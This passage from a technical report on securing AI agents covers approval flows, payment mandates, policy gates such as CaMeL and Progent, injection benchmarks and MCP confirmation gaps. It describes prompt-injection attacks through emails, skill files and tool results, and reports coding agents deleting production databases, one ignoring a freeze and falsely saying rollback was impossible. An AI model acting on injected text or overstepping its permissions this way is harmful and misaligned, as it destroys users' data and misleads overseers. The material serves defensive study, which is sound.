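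The service should also notify every old address and device before the change takes effect, and allow time for an objection. An owner who reads mail once a day would probably see the warning within a three-day waiting period. But if a thief already has the account, the wait gives them three more days with it. The service can limit the damage by freezing payments, messages and changes to contact details in the meantime. If anyone objects, a person should review the case, since the objector may be the thief.

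Having a second employee review a request makes sense for accounts with large audiences or balances, and for unusual combinations, such as a new address, a new device and a request to switch off two-factor authentication. Reviewing every forgotten password this way would be too slow. The reviewer needs the account's records as well as the chat, because an attacker may have nothing more than a convincing story.

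### Confirmation, authentication and authorization

The Instagram takeovers also show why asking "Are you sure?" is not a sufficient control. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which determines what they may do. Confirmation is a separate matter again, and establishes only that the person wants the action. The online shop's helpdesk, with its €500 limit on refunds by one employee, shows how a request can pass two of these checks and fail the third:

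| Request | Confirmation: does the user want this? | Authentication: is this the user? | Authorization: may this user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks the assistant to reset a customer's password | Yes, the person asking wants it | No | The customer may do it |
| The assistant follows a stranger's email and prepares a €400 refund in an employee's session | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee deliberately requests a €2,000 refund | Yes | Yes | Only with a second person's agreement |

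A confirmation box would not have slowed down the Instagram attackers, because they wanted the action they had requested. A fresh fingerprint scan would not stop the fraudulent €400 refund if the employee thought they were just unlocking their session. Step-up authentication protects against such fraud only if the employee can see which action their proof of identity will authorize.

European payment rules have required such a link for years. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the code authenticating a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, that the payer must see both, and that changing either invalidates the code. They extend this principle to agents, arguing that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval covers exactly the action that the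 software then carries out.

### Approval on a separate device

The shop's €2,000 refund needs a manager, who may be at home when the assistant prepares it. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for asking a person on another device, usually their phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, wrote it before such assistants existed, for cases such as a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer in a branch. For the refund, it would work like this:

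1. The shop's software contacts the identity provider, the service that manages its employees' sign-ins, and proves its own identity. It specifies which manager to ask and what access it needs. It can add a short message for the manager to read.
2. The identity provider checks the request and immediately returns a reference number with an expiry time.
3. The identity provider sends a prompt to the manager's phone. The manager proves their identity, for example with a passkey, and approves or refuses.
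4. The software learns the result in one of three ways. It can ask repeatedly, by default at least five seconds apart ("poll"). It can wait for a notification and then collect the result ("ping"), or receive the result directly ("push").
5. If the manager approves, the result includes an access token. The software presents the token to the refund system, which still has to check that this manager may approve this amount.

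Older web sign-in standards assume that the user is at a browser when an application asks for access, but *AI Identity* notes that agents often act long after the user has left. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that with Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an agent can continue other work while it waits for approval. The example request in the CIBA standard expires after 120 seconds, so the software has to request a longer expiry time if the manager may not be available to answer right away.

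CIBA does not guarantee that the manager knows what they are approving. The message is optional, and Fernandez and colleagues intended it mainly as a visual link between two screens, such as a five-character code that appears on both. ConnectID (2026), an Australian scheme for sharing identity details, is stricter and requires a readable statement of purpose when a business requests a customer's details through CIBA.

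*Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them*, published by Auth0, which sells identity software, describes a purchase that the user must approve on their phone. The phone shows the question "Do you want to buy 3 headphones", and no token is issued until the user agrees. Ordinary code builds the question from the product and quantity in the tool call, so the model can't describe the purchase as something else. But the question leaves out the price and the seller.

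Auth0 also describes the token as limited to that specific action, but the permission in its sample code, `product:buy`, does not specify the headphones or the quantity. Unless the shop's server checks those details separately, a faulty or compromised tool could use the token for a different purchase. Developers can prevent this by combining CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that puts details such as the amount and payee into the request.

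Another weakness is that anyone who can start a request can send a prompt to the user's phone. CIBA has an optional defence, a "user code" that the user must give the software before it can send a prompt. The software must not store the code, so it has to ask for it each time. This works in a call centre but not for an agent that acts overnight, when nobody is there to supply the code. Such an agent has to be limited in how often it can send prompts instead.

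Two papers take different but compatible positions on how much a second device adds. *I-HITL* (2026) warns that many designs do not specify how the human's approval reaches the service, and that an approval given through the agent's own platform is exposed to that platform. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second device over a confirmation on the agent's own computer, provided that trusted software displayed the confirmation. Their approvers were simulations and language models, not people. A phone helps most if an attacker has taken over the whole computer, including the software that displays the question. It helps less if the attacker controls only the model, because the attacker then cannot change a question that other software writes.

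### Signed payment mandates

CIBA obtains permission when the agent needs it. For payments, a shop or bank may also want evidence afterwards of what the customer agreed to. A signed mandate provides this evidence in a machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy, signed with a key that the agent doesn't control. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in 2025, uses this approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes AP2 as carrying a person's authorization through to the completed payment.

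If the user is present, the mandate can describe the exact purchase. Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent to order packaging. The agent finds 500 boxes for €180 including delivery, and trusted software shows the employee the items, the seller and the total. The employee signs with a passkey. If the agent or the seller later changes the price to €190, the signature no longer matches and the payment service rejects the payment.

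If the employee will be absent at the time of purchase, they have to sign limits in advance, because nobody knows the exact purchase yet. The limits might permit one order of boxes of a given size, from either of two suppliers, for at most €200, before Friday. The agent then looks for an offer, and the payment service compares the final order with the signed limits. If the best offer is €215, the agent has to ask the employee again.

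*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for services in general. The user reads a draft mandate in plain language and signs it with a passkey. For each request from the agent, the service checks, among other things, that the signature is valid and that the mandate has not expired and permits the action. Some actions also need a new, single-use approval for that exact action. For example, the design requires this approval before an agent publishes a software package, because a malicious package could reach many users.

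A mandate signed in advance protects the user less than approval of a finished order, because an attacker who controls a supplier's web page can still steer the agent to poor boxes at €199. As with the shop's refunds, the mandate needs a limit on the total as well as on each order. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require the user to fix every detail of a delegated permission or explicitly leave it open within a stated limit. They also require the permission to expire after a set number of uses.

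With a valid signature, a merchant could also prove that the customer's device signed the order, but not that the customer saw the real price. A passkey signs the data it receives but does not display it, so the user sees whatever the app or web page shows. If the page shows €18 but the data contains €180, the signature is valid for €180. Whether the customer sees the real price depends on who controls the display, which is the reason to keep the agent's own description out of it.

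### Rightful owners who fail the check

Stricter controls are easiest to justify for payments, because a customer whose purchase fails can usually try again. In account recovery, the people who fail a check include owners who have lost what it relies on. For example, an owner cannot approve a CIBA request on a lost phone or read a code sent to a closed mailbox.

Meta had strong reasons to make recovery easier. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security says that recovering an Instagram account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people with stolen accounts could find no way to reach a human. In December 2025, Meta announced that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year. This was a relative increase, so it could mean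 a rise from 30% to 39% or from 70% to 91%. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rate, so readers can't tell how many owners still fail to recover their accounts.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 account recovery requests a month, 200 of them from thieves, and starts sending reset links only to addresses on file. This stops all 200 thefts but also locks out 980 of the 9,800 real owners, the 10% who no longer have access to their old mailbox. The restriction is worthwhile if a theft is at least five times as bad as a lockout, which seems likely if the lockout lasts a few days and much less likely if it is permanent.

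The service can shorten the lockouts by offering those 980 people another route, but the thieves will try it too. Thieves made up 2% of the original requests and would make up about 17% of the 1,180 requests on the new route, so a quick chat with an assistant is a poor way to decide these requests. Employees could review all of them in 295 hours a month at 15 minutes each, which is roughly the work of two people. The assistant could still collect documents and explain the process, as long as an employee makes the decision.

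Services can also ask owners to register a second passkey or print recovery codes while they are still signed in, so that fewer of them need this route. Some people will ignore the request, and others will lose the codes along with the phone.

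## Checking tool calls in code before they run

Meta's password reset lacked an ownership check on one route to one tool. Developers of an assistant with ten tools could forget a check in many more places, so they often send every tool call through a single gate that applies a written policy. The gate can sit in the host application or in front of the tool servers, as long as the model can't change or bypass it.

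### The enforcement point

The gate runs after the model writes a tool call and before any tool acts on it. Its inputs are the proposed call with all its arguments, the user's identity, the task, and the history of what the assistant has read and done. The identity has to come from the sign-in system, and the task from the user or the company's own software, because an attacker may influence anything the model writes. The gate then allows the call, refuses it, modifies it or asks a person.

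A policy for the online shop's mail tool might look like this:

```
check_send_mail(call, user, task, history):
    on any error:                                       REFUSE
    if user may not send from the helpdesk mailbox:     REFUSE
    if user has sent 30 messages in the last hour:      REFUSE
    if source(call.to) is untrusted:                    REFUSE
    if an attachment belongs to another order:          REFUSE

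    call.bcc = empty                                    (MODIFY)

    if call.to == task.order.customer_email
       and call.text is a standard reply
       and history contains no text from outsiders:     ALLOW

    otherwise: show user the final message and          ASK
```

Suppose an employee has opened order 4817 and asks the assistant to tell the customer about a delay. The model issues a call to send the standard delay notice to the customer's address on the order. No refusal rule applies and the session contains no outsider's text, so the message goes out at once.

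The employee then wants a personal apology, and the model adds a hidden copy to a manager. The gate deletes the hidden copy. Because the text is not a standard reply, the gate shows the employee the final message and waits.

Next, the assistant reads a stranger's email with instructions to send documents for this order to a new address. The model requests a tool call to email the invoice there. The gate blocks the call because the address came from the stranger's email, even though the employee is allowed to send mail and the invoice belongs to the right order.

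These checks fail if the model can reach the mail service another way, or if something changes the call after it is checked. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore lets only one small program, the executor, contact outside services. The gate writes the approved request in a fixed form, including the user, session, recipient and attachment, and computes a code from it with a secret key. The executor recomputes the code just before it acts. If the recipient has changed, the codes differ and the executor sends nothing. In 29 trials, the executor refused all 25 manipulated requests and accepted the four genuine ones. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds, which users won't notice because a model takes half a second or more to respond.

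### Fewer and narrower tools

Developers don't need rules for tools they don't give the assistant. For the tools they do provide, NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* suggest asking whether they would deliberately expose the same interface to the internet. A tool that runs any database query fails this test. A function that takes an order number and returns the delivery status is much safer to expose, because the developer has written the query and the model supplies only the number.

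Narrow tools also make the policy easier to write. A rule for a refund function with two arguments needs a few conditions, while a rule for a general command line has to cover every program on the computer and every way of writing a command.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how much protection comes from removing tools. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, an unprotected agent carried out 152 injected instructions. When a model first removed the tools that the task did not seem to need, the number fell to 20. Removing tools can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs.

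### Permissions tied to the user

NVIDIA recommends that every call run under the authority of the person using the assistant. The service behind the tool should itself check whether that person has permission.

This leaves much of the confused deputy problem unsolved. A helpdesk employee may be allowed to read 40,000 customer records, and an injected instruction runs under the same login as the employee's own request. The gate should therefore permit only actions that the user is allowed to take and the task requires. A question about order 4817 requires one record. The shop could enforce this limit with a short-lived token for that order, so that the database refuses access to the other 39,999 records even if the gate has a fault.

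### Limits on arguments, amounts and rates

For a refund, the gate can check that the order exists, the amount does not exceed the price and the money goes to the original card. It also has to count the total refunded. An attacker can spread refunds over several sessions, so the gate should keep a running total for each employee and each customer across sessions.

Counting is easy to get wrong when calls run in parallel. If the daily limit is €500 and the shop has already refunded €450, two simultaneous calls for €50 can each read the old total and pass. The gate has to reserve the amount before it lets a call proceed.

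In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a general system for such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. The software applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. As in *Sapien*, a language model writes the rules for each task.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

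The model revises the policy after reading untrusted content, which is the weak point. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. On AgentDojo, 6% of the changes needed approval. The guarantee depends on what somebody approved earlier. If the posting rule still allows any Slack recipient and an attacker gets it narrowed to their own name, the change takes effect automatically because it adds no permission.

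With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful as before. In this test, they automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the revision problem by having the model write the rules once, before any tool runs. These rules list permitted and forbidden commands, files and websites, and the user can review and correct them. A forbidden entry overrides a permitted one, and anything on neither list goes to the user for approval. The operator's rules, such as a ban on reading stored keys, override those written for the task. This approach is simpler than Progent's, but a policy written before the agent opens Alice's email can't include the tools her list requires.

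Developers also have to decide whether to tell the model why a call was refused. NVIDIA advises hiding the reason, so that nobody can discover tools by probing. Progent returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. As a compromise, Ma and Schmid use a fixed set of replies that contain no protected data, such as a suggestion to save a draft and request approval. In 50 tasks under attack, these replies raised the completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

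### Tracking where a value came from

Limits on a tool call's arguments don't help much when safe and harmful values look alike. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible email. The code that checks the call therefore needs a record of where the recipient's address came from.

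FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to data for this purpose. Applied to the shop's third message, it would work roughly like this:

1. The employee asks the assistant to check the latest email about order 4817 and send the customer the invoice. The software labels the request as trusted.
2. The order system returns the address that the customer confirmed when she opened her account. This is trusted too.
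3. The mail tool returns the email, which gives a different address for invoices. The software stores the text in a variable called `mail_7`, labels it untrusted and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. A second model with no tools extracts the address from the email. The result goes into another variable, `address_1`, which inherits the untrusted label.
5. The planning model requests a message to `address_1`. The gate looks up the label and refuses. Had the model chosen the address from the order, the message would have gone out.

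If the customer really does have a new address for invoices, the employee has to confirm it with her and enter it, which takes a minute and makes the employee responsible for the change.

The variables matter because nobody can reliably trace a value through a language model. If the planning model had read the email directly, it could have copied the address from either the email or the order, and the software could not have determined which. FIDES would then have to treat everything the model wrote afterwards as untrusted.

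A separate label records who may read each piece of data. Suppose the customer and the helpdesk staff may read the order, while the staff and the accountant may read a note about her credit. Any text based on both may go only to the overlap:

{customer, staff} ∩ {staff, accountant} = {staff}

The gate can require that only trusted content influenced the decision to send, that every recipient is entitled to read the data, or both. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies these rules to an agent's command line, explains that if either condition is enough, data can still reach someone who is not entitled to it, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. The model could still send data to the wrong person by mistake, so the shop should require both conditions for credit notes.

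With these rules, none of the AgentDojo attacks truly succeeded against FIDES, partly because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and trusting a single comment box by mistake can defeat the whole scheme.

Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, an unprotected agent with GPT-4o completed 84%, and FIDES completed 50%. The paper's headline improvement of 8 percentage points is over a simpler agent under similar rules, which completed 42%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, recovered some of the lost performance by giving the planning model the rules that apply, so that it reads untrusted text only when it has to. Their agent completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any human approval.

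Labels also work only if the software attaches them to the right data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that contained no instruction but made false data look as if it belonged to a trusted field. Of the defences tested, only the strict mode of a system called CaMeL stopped every attack. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% through, and the other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

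### Plans fixed before untrusted content is read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), plans every step before it reads anything an attacker could have written. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model receives only the user's request and makes the plan, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted data. The plan is a short program. If the employee asks the assistant to send a customer the tracking number from the carrier's latest email, the program finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the number, and sends it to the address on the order.

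The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't add a step, but it can still cause the model to return a false tracking number. CaMeL therefore also labels the data and, before each tool call, runs a policy written as a Python function.

The policies are essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model bypassed its own restriction by writing a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This gave control back to whoever had written the file. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

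Planning in advance also requires knowing the format of each tool's output. An ordinary agent can work out the format from a result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that processes the result before seeing an example. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers therefore have to document every tool's output format. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time effort, which seems fair for a company's own tools but less so for hundreds of third-party tools.

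Some tasks can't follow a fixed plan because the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES partly addresses this by limiting what the planning model receives from the quarantined model. If the next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request, for example, the planning model can receive only a yes or no. An attacker may be able to falsify that answer and so put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but a yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction.

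Agents that click through websites are harder to protect because the screen is untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to these agents and found that fake cookie notices and altered pixels could still misdirect them, even when additional models checked the screen.

### How the systems did in later tests

In 2025, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Tests by other researchers in 2026 were much less favourable. Ma and Schmid compared CaMeL and Progent with their own system, using AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrites each attack several times, based on whether the previous version worked. They also ran AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. All the figures in the table are for GPT-4o-mini.

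| Test | Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks (Ma and Schmid) | None | 31.5% | 70% |
| | Progent | 3.8% | 61% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 61% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 30% |
| AgentDojo without the office tasks, adapting attacks (Ma and colleagues) | None | 52.4% | 67% |
| | Progent | 7.7% | 63% |
| | CaMeL | under 1% | 26% |
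| AgentDyn, adapting attacks (Ma and colleagues) | None | 59.1% | 47% |
| | Progent | 12.7% | 7% |

The two AgentDojo tests show the same main trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished, while Progent lets some attacks through and leaves far fewer tasks unfinished. Adapting the attacks made little difference against either system, but it raised the success rate against one text filter from 0% to 28%. Rewording an injection can get it past software that reads the text, but doesn't change which calls a policy allows.

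GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, which hurts CaMeL most because its planner has to write correct programs. In Ma and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed 53% of the same tasks with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, twice as many as with GPT-4o-mini. FIDES also improved with a stronger model. The table probably overstates how much these systems reduce task completion with current models, though it doesn't show by how much.

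The attack rates are also out of date. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the AgentDojo attacks without added protection, so that benchmark's fixed attacks can no longer show whether a gate helps such models. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions, or in files of reusable instructions called skills, still worked. Across three benchmarks of this kind, the average success rate for five models ranged from 23% to 38% without protection and from 5% to 11% with ClawGuard. For GPT-5.4, the success rate of attacks through skill files fell from 30% to 6%.

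ClawGuard kept 87.4% of the agents' normal task completion when the testers refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when they granted up to three per task. The testers also refused every request in the security tests, so the attack success rates correspond to the 87.4% figure. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many attacks would succeed if a user granted up to three requests per task.

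### Two deleted databases

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent will destroy data when no attacker is involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

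The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. A separate development database, with no login to the production one, would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive announced such a separation afterwards. A gate configured to enforce the freeze could also have blocked every command that writes data. Provenance tracking would not have helped, because all the instructions came from Lemkin.

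In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Railway later recovered the data.

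A token limited to web domains would have stopped this deletion. A gate on the agent's tools might not have stopped it if the agent could run arbitrary commands and send its own request to Railway, so the service that stores the data has to enforce permissions too.

### Dry runs, undo and backups

Some bad calls will pass every check, so developers also need ways to discover or reverse them. A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. For a database, the gate can run a deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only once the software confirms it. The gate counts the affected rows and cancels the transaction. If the user asked to remove three test accounts and the count is 1,206, the gate blocks the real call.

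A dry run can make permanent changes. In MySQL, a common database system, dropping a table automatically commits the transaction, so the dry run would delete the table and couldn't be rolled back. Developers can test such commands on a copy of the data instead. For an email or a payment to another company, the gate can show a preview, but it can't test the effect on the recipient.

Undo works best when the tool never deletes anything immediately. The tool can hide a record and leave permanent deletion to a separate program that runs a week later and that the agent has no permission to start. A mail tool can hold messages for ten minutes. The delay helps only if someone checks the messages during that time, and it annoys customers waiting for an answer. For some lasting changes, NVIDIA suggests that the assistant instead fill in a form and give the user a link to it, so that the user can correct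 and submit it.

Backups are the last resort. They should be in a different account from the data, under a login that the agent can't use, and someone has to practise restoring them. Restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work, and backups can't reverse a leak.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Users often delegate because they don't know what needs doing. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, "pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and payee open, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves open. The fixed attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-4o-mini in 43%, 64% and 88% of cases, respectively.

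The most open-ended requests are the hardest to write a policy for. Progent often limits them to read-only tools, which is safe but doesn't complete the task. This helps explain why it completed only 7% of the AgentDyn tasks. ROPE, which instead checks whether sensitive arguments can be traced back to the user, completed 43% and let through 2.9% of the adaptive attacks. It may be easier to protect a few important values than to predict every tool a task will need. But ROPE and AgentDyn share a lead author, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

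*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policies for Progent error-prone, even with the software's tools for checking them. Shi and colleagues did reduce successful attacks on a second benchmark to 0% with manual rules, from 3.9% with rules written by a model. The attacks that got past the model's rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which to trust. A company that chooses its own tools knows this, but someone who installs tools from a public directory usually doesn't.

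### Permitted calls that add up to harm

All four attacks that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo used actions that its policy allowed, three of them with the wrong recipient or missing context. ClawGuard's remaining failures on skill files were subtler. One skill file contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to remove paragraphs about topics such as climate or diversity from a document. The user had asked the agent to open, edit and save the document, so no rule about tools or files could have flagged the deletions.

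*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists harmful combinations of permitted calls among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. Suppose the helpdesk assistant is allowed to invite suppliers to a shared folder and to save customer lists in shared folders. If it does both with the same folder, a supplier gets the list. The gate can catch this if it treats saving a file as sending it to everyone who can open the folder. It also has to check invitations, because the list may already be in the folder when a supplier is invited.

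Some rules apply to a whole run rather than a single call. For example, the shop might require the assistant to close every temporary account it opens for a contractor. CaMeLoT notes that CaMeL's policies can't naturally express a requirement that something eventually happen. A gate that runs only when the assistant calls a tool can't detect a call the assistant never makes, so the shop needs a separate program that checks for temporary accounts still open past their closing date.

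## Which software asks the user before a tool runs

Some tool calls, such as sending a message, need the user's approval first. When an assistant reaches its tools through MCP, the host application can ask the user before it forwards the call, or the tool server can ask before it acts on the call. Developers on each side often leave this to the other, and then neither program asks.

### How both sides can fail to ask

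Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that host applications show the user a call's inputs and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These are recommendations ("SHOULD"), not requirements ("MUST"), so the protocol doesn't stop an application from forwarding every call without asking.

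A tool server usually has no window of its own, so it asks the user through elicitation, in which the host application displays the server's question. This works only if the application has declared that it can display such questions. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to handle cases where the user declines or the application fails to process the question, but it does not specify whether the tool should run when the application can't display questions.

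*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database server whose tool for deleting an entire database asks the user to confirm first. If the host application doesn't support elicitation, the tool deletes the database without asking. By default, two popular applications, Cline and LibreChat, neither display the server's questions nor ask the user themselves before MCP tool calls, so someone who connects this server to either one gets no warning. The developers of another server, for the mapping program QGIS, switched off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't.

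The server also can't detect whether the host application has already asked the user, so the user may have to answer the same question twice if both ask.

### Labels on tools

A server can attach labels to its tools to help the host application decide when to ask. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the four labels in use since March 2025, which it calls hints:

| Label | What it tells the application | Assumed if missing |
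|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It makes changes |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding to it | They can |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems or people | It does |

An application that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But a malicious server can label a tool "read-only" and use it to delete the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in its TypeScript toolkit documentation, tells applications never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. In practice, most applications trust any server that the user has installed.

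The rule could be loosened to let an application add prompts based on any server's labels, but skip them only if the label comes from a trusted server. A false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary prompt, while a false "read-only" label can remove one that the user needed.

Even accurate labels have no effect if the application ignores them. According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP application showed labels in its approval prompts in March 2026. An interest group is considering more labels, such as one for sensitive data. Model Context Protocol still lists the relation between labels and human approval as one of the group's open questions.

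### Confirmation fields that the model fills in

Some servers delete data only if the tool call contains a field such as `confirm=true`. The model writes the whole call, including that field, so the field doesn't show that the user approved the deletion. Other servers return a preview and a code, and delete the data when the model repeats the call with the code. The model can also do this without asking the user.

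In tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Yao and colleagues found little sign that a confirmation field makes the model reconsider an accidental call. They asked it to delete a note from a server with such a field, and in 135 of 160 runs it filled in the field on its first call, before the server had asked for it and without asking the user. A confirmation field counts as approval only if the host application fills it in after a person clicks a button and the model cannot set it.

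### How often tool servers ask

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. They started with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry and kept the 17,554 that were public, active, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these they took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. Each of the 800 counts as about 22 repositories in the estimates, so the 200 popular projects do not dominate the results.

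A program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, mostly because of words such as "delete" or "send" in their names. Yao and colleagues selected 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies labelled each one independently, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers counted 269 tools as destructive, meaning that at least one possible call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

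The program missed many destructive tools, however. In 40 repositories where the models listed every tool, it had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive ones. Yao and colleagues added the missed tools to their estimate:

| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Runs the tool, with no destructive label | 70% |
| Runs the tool, but labels it destructive | 20% |
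| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but runs the tool if the application can't ask | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%), and only about one in 200 requires a person's answer before it runs. Leaving out any one of the 40 repositories changes the 90% to between 87% and 91%. The split between the first two rows is much less certain because it depends heavily on those repositories.

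Two people checked the models' labels on 60 tools. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. They could confidently classify 56 of the tools as destructive or not, and they agreed with the models on 51 of those. The models had labeled the other five as destructive, but the people considered their actions, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools, which is too few to change the overall findings.

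Servers that ask the user before running a tool can often run it without an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host application can't display the question, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model, and 38 refuse.

### How often host applications ask

Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source projects, made up of 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. They had an AI coding agent trace what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each. A second agent from another company repeated this for 20 of the projects and got the same result for each.

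Seven of the applications, including the code editors VS Code and Zed, ask the user before ordinary MCP calls. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses the tool's labels to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code lets a language model decide. The other 32, which are 16 applications (including Goose, Open WebUI and n8n) and all 16 toolkits, have no approval step by default. Only six of those 32 show the user questions sent by a server.

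A developer may add approval to the finished product, which makes the result for toolkits less alarming. Twelve of the 16 toolkits provide an approval option or a place to insert a check, but the basic examples in their documentation include neither.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each project. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, no approval step would stop the call. Including the toolkits raises this to 74.9%. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the figure for applications fell to 47.5%. That is almost exactly the result if the seven added no unapproved pairs (60.7% × 25/32 = 47.4%). However, Yao and colleagues relied on documentation for these seven products, and they do not count a call as unapproved when a language model decides whether to allow it.

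The percentages are shares of software combinations, so they don't measure how people use the software. If most people use the few applications that ask first, far fewer than half of real destructive calls run without approval. The share could be higher if many users have switched the prompts off.

### Injected deletions

Yao and colleagues tested what happens without an approval step by connecting four of the toolkits to a small server they built to store notes. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The list contained an injected instruction to delete "tax records 2025". They worded the instruction in four ways, including as a housekeeping rule and as an error message, and tested it with a server that only labelled the deletion tool as destructive and with one that required a confirmation field.

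Four low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, about 50%, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini deleted them in 215 of its 240 runs, Mistral Small in 101 and Gemma 4 in 10. A fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The 50% rate therefore reflects the choice of models and is little evidence of how the stronger models in leading products would behave.

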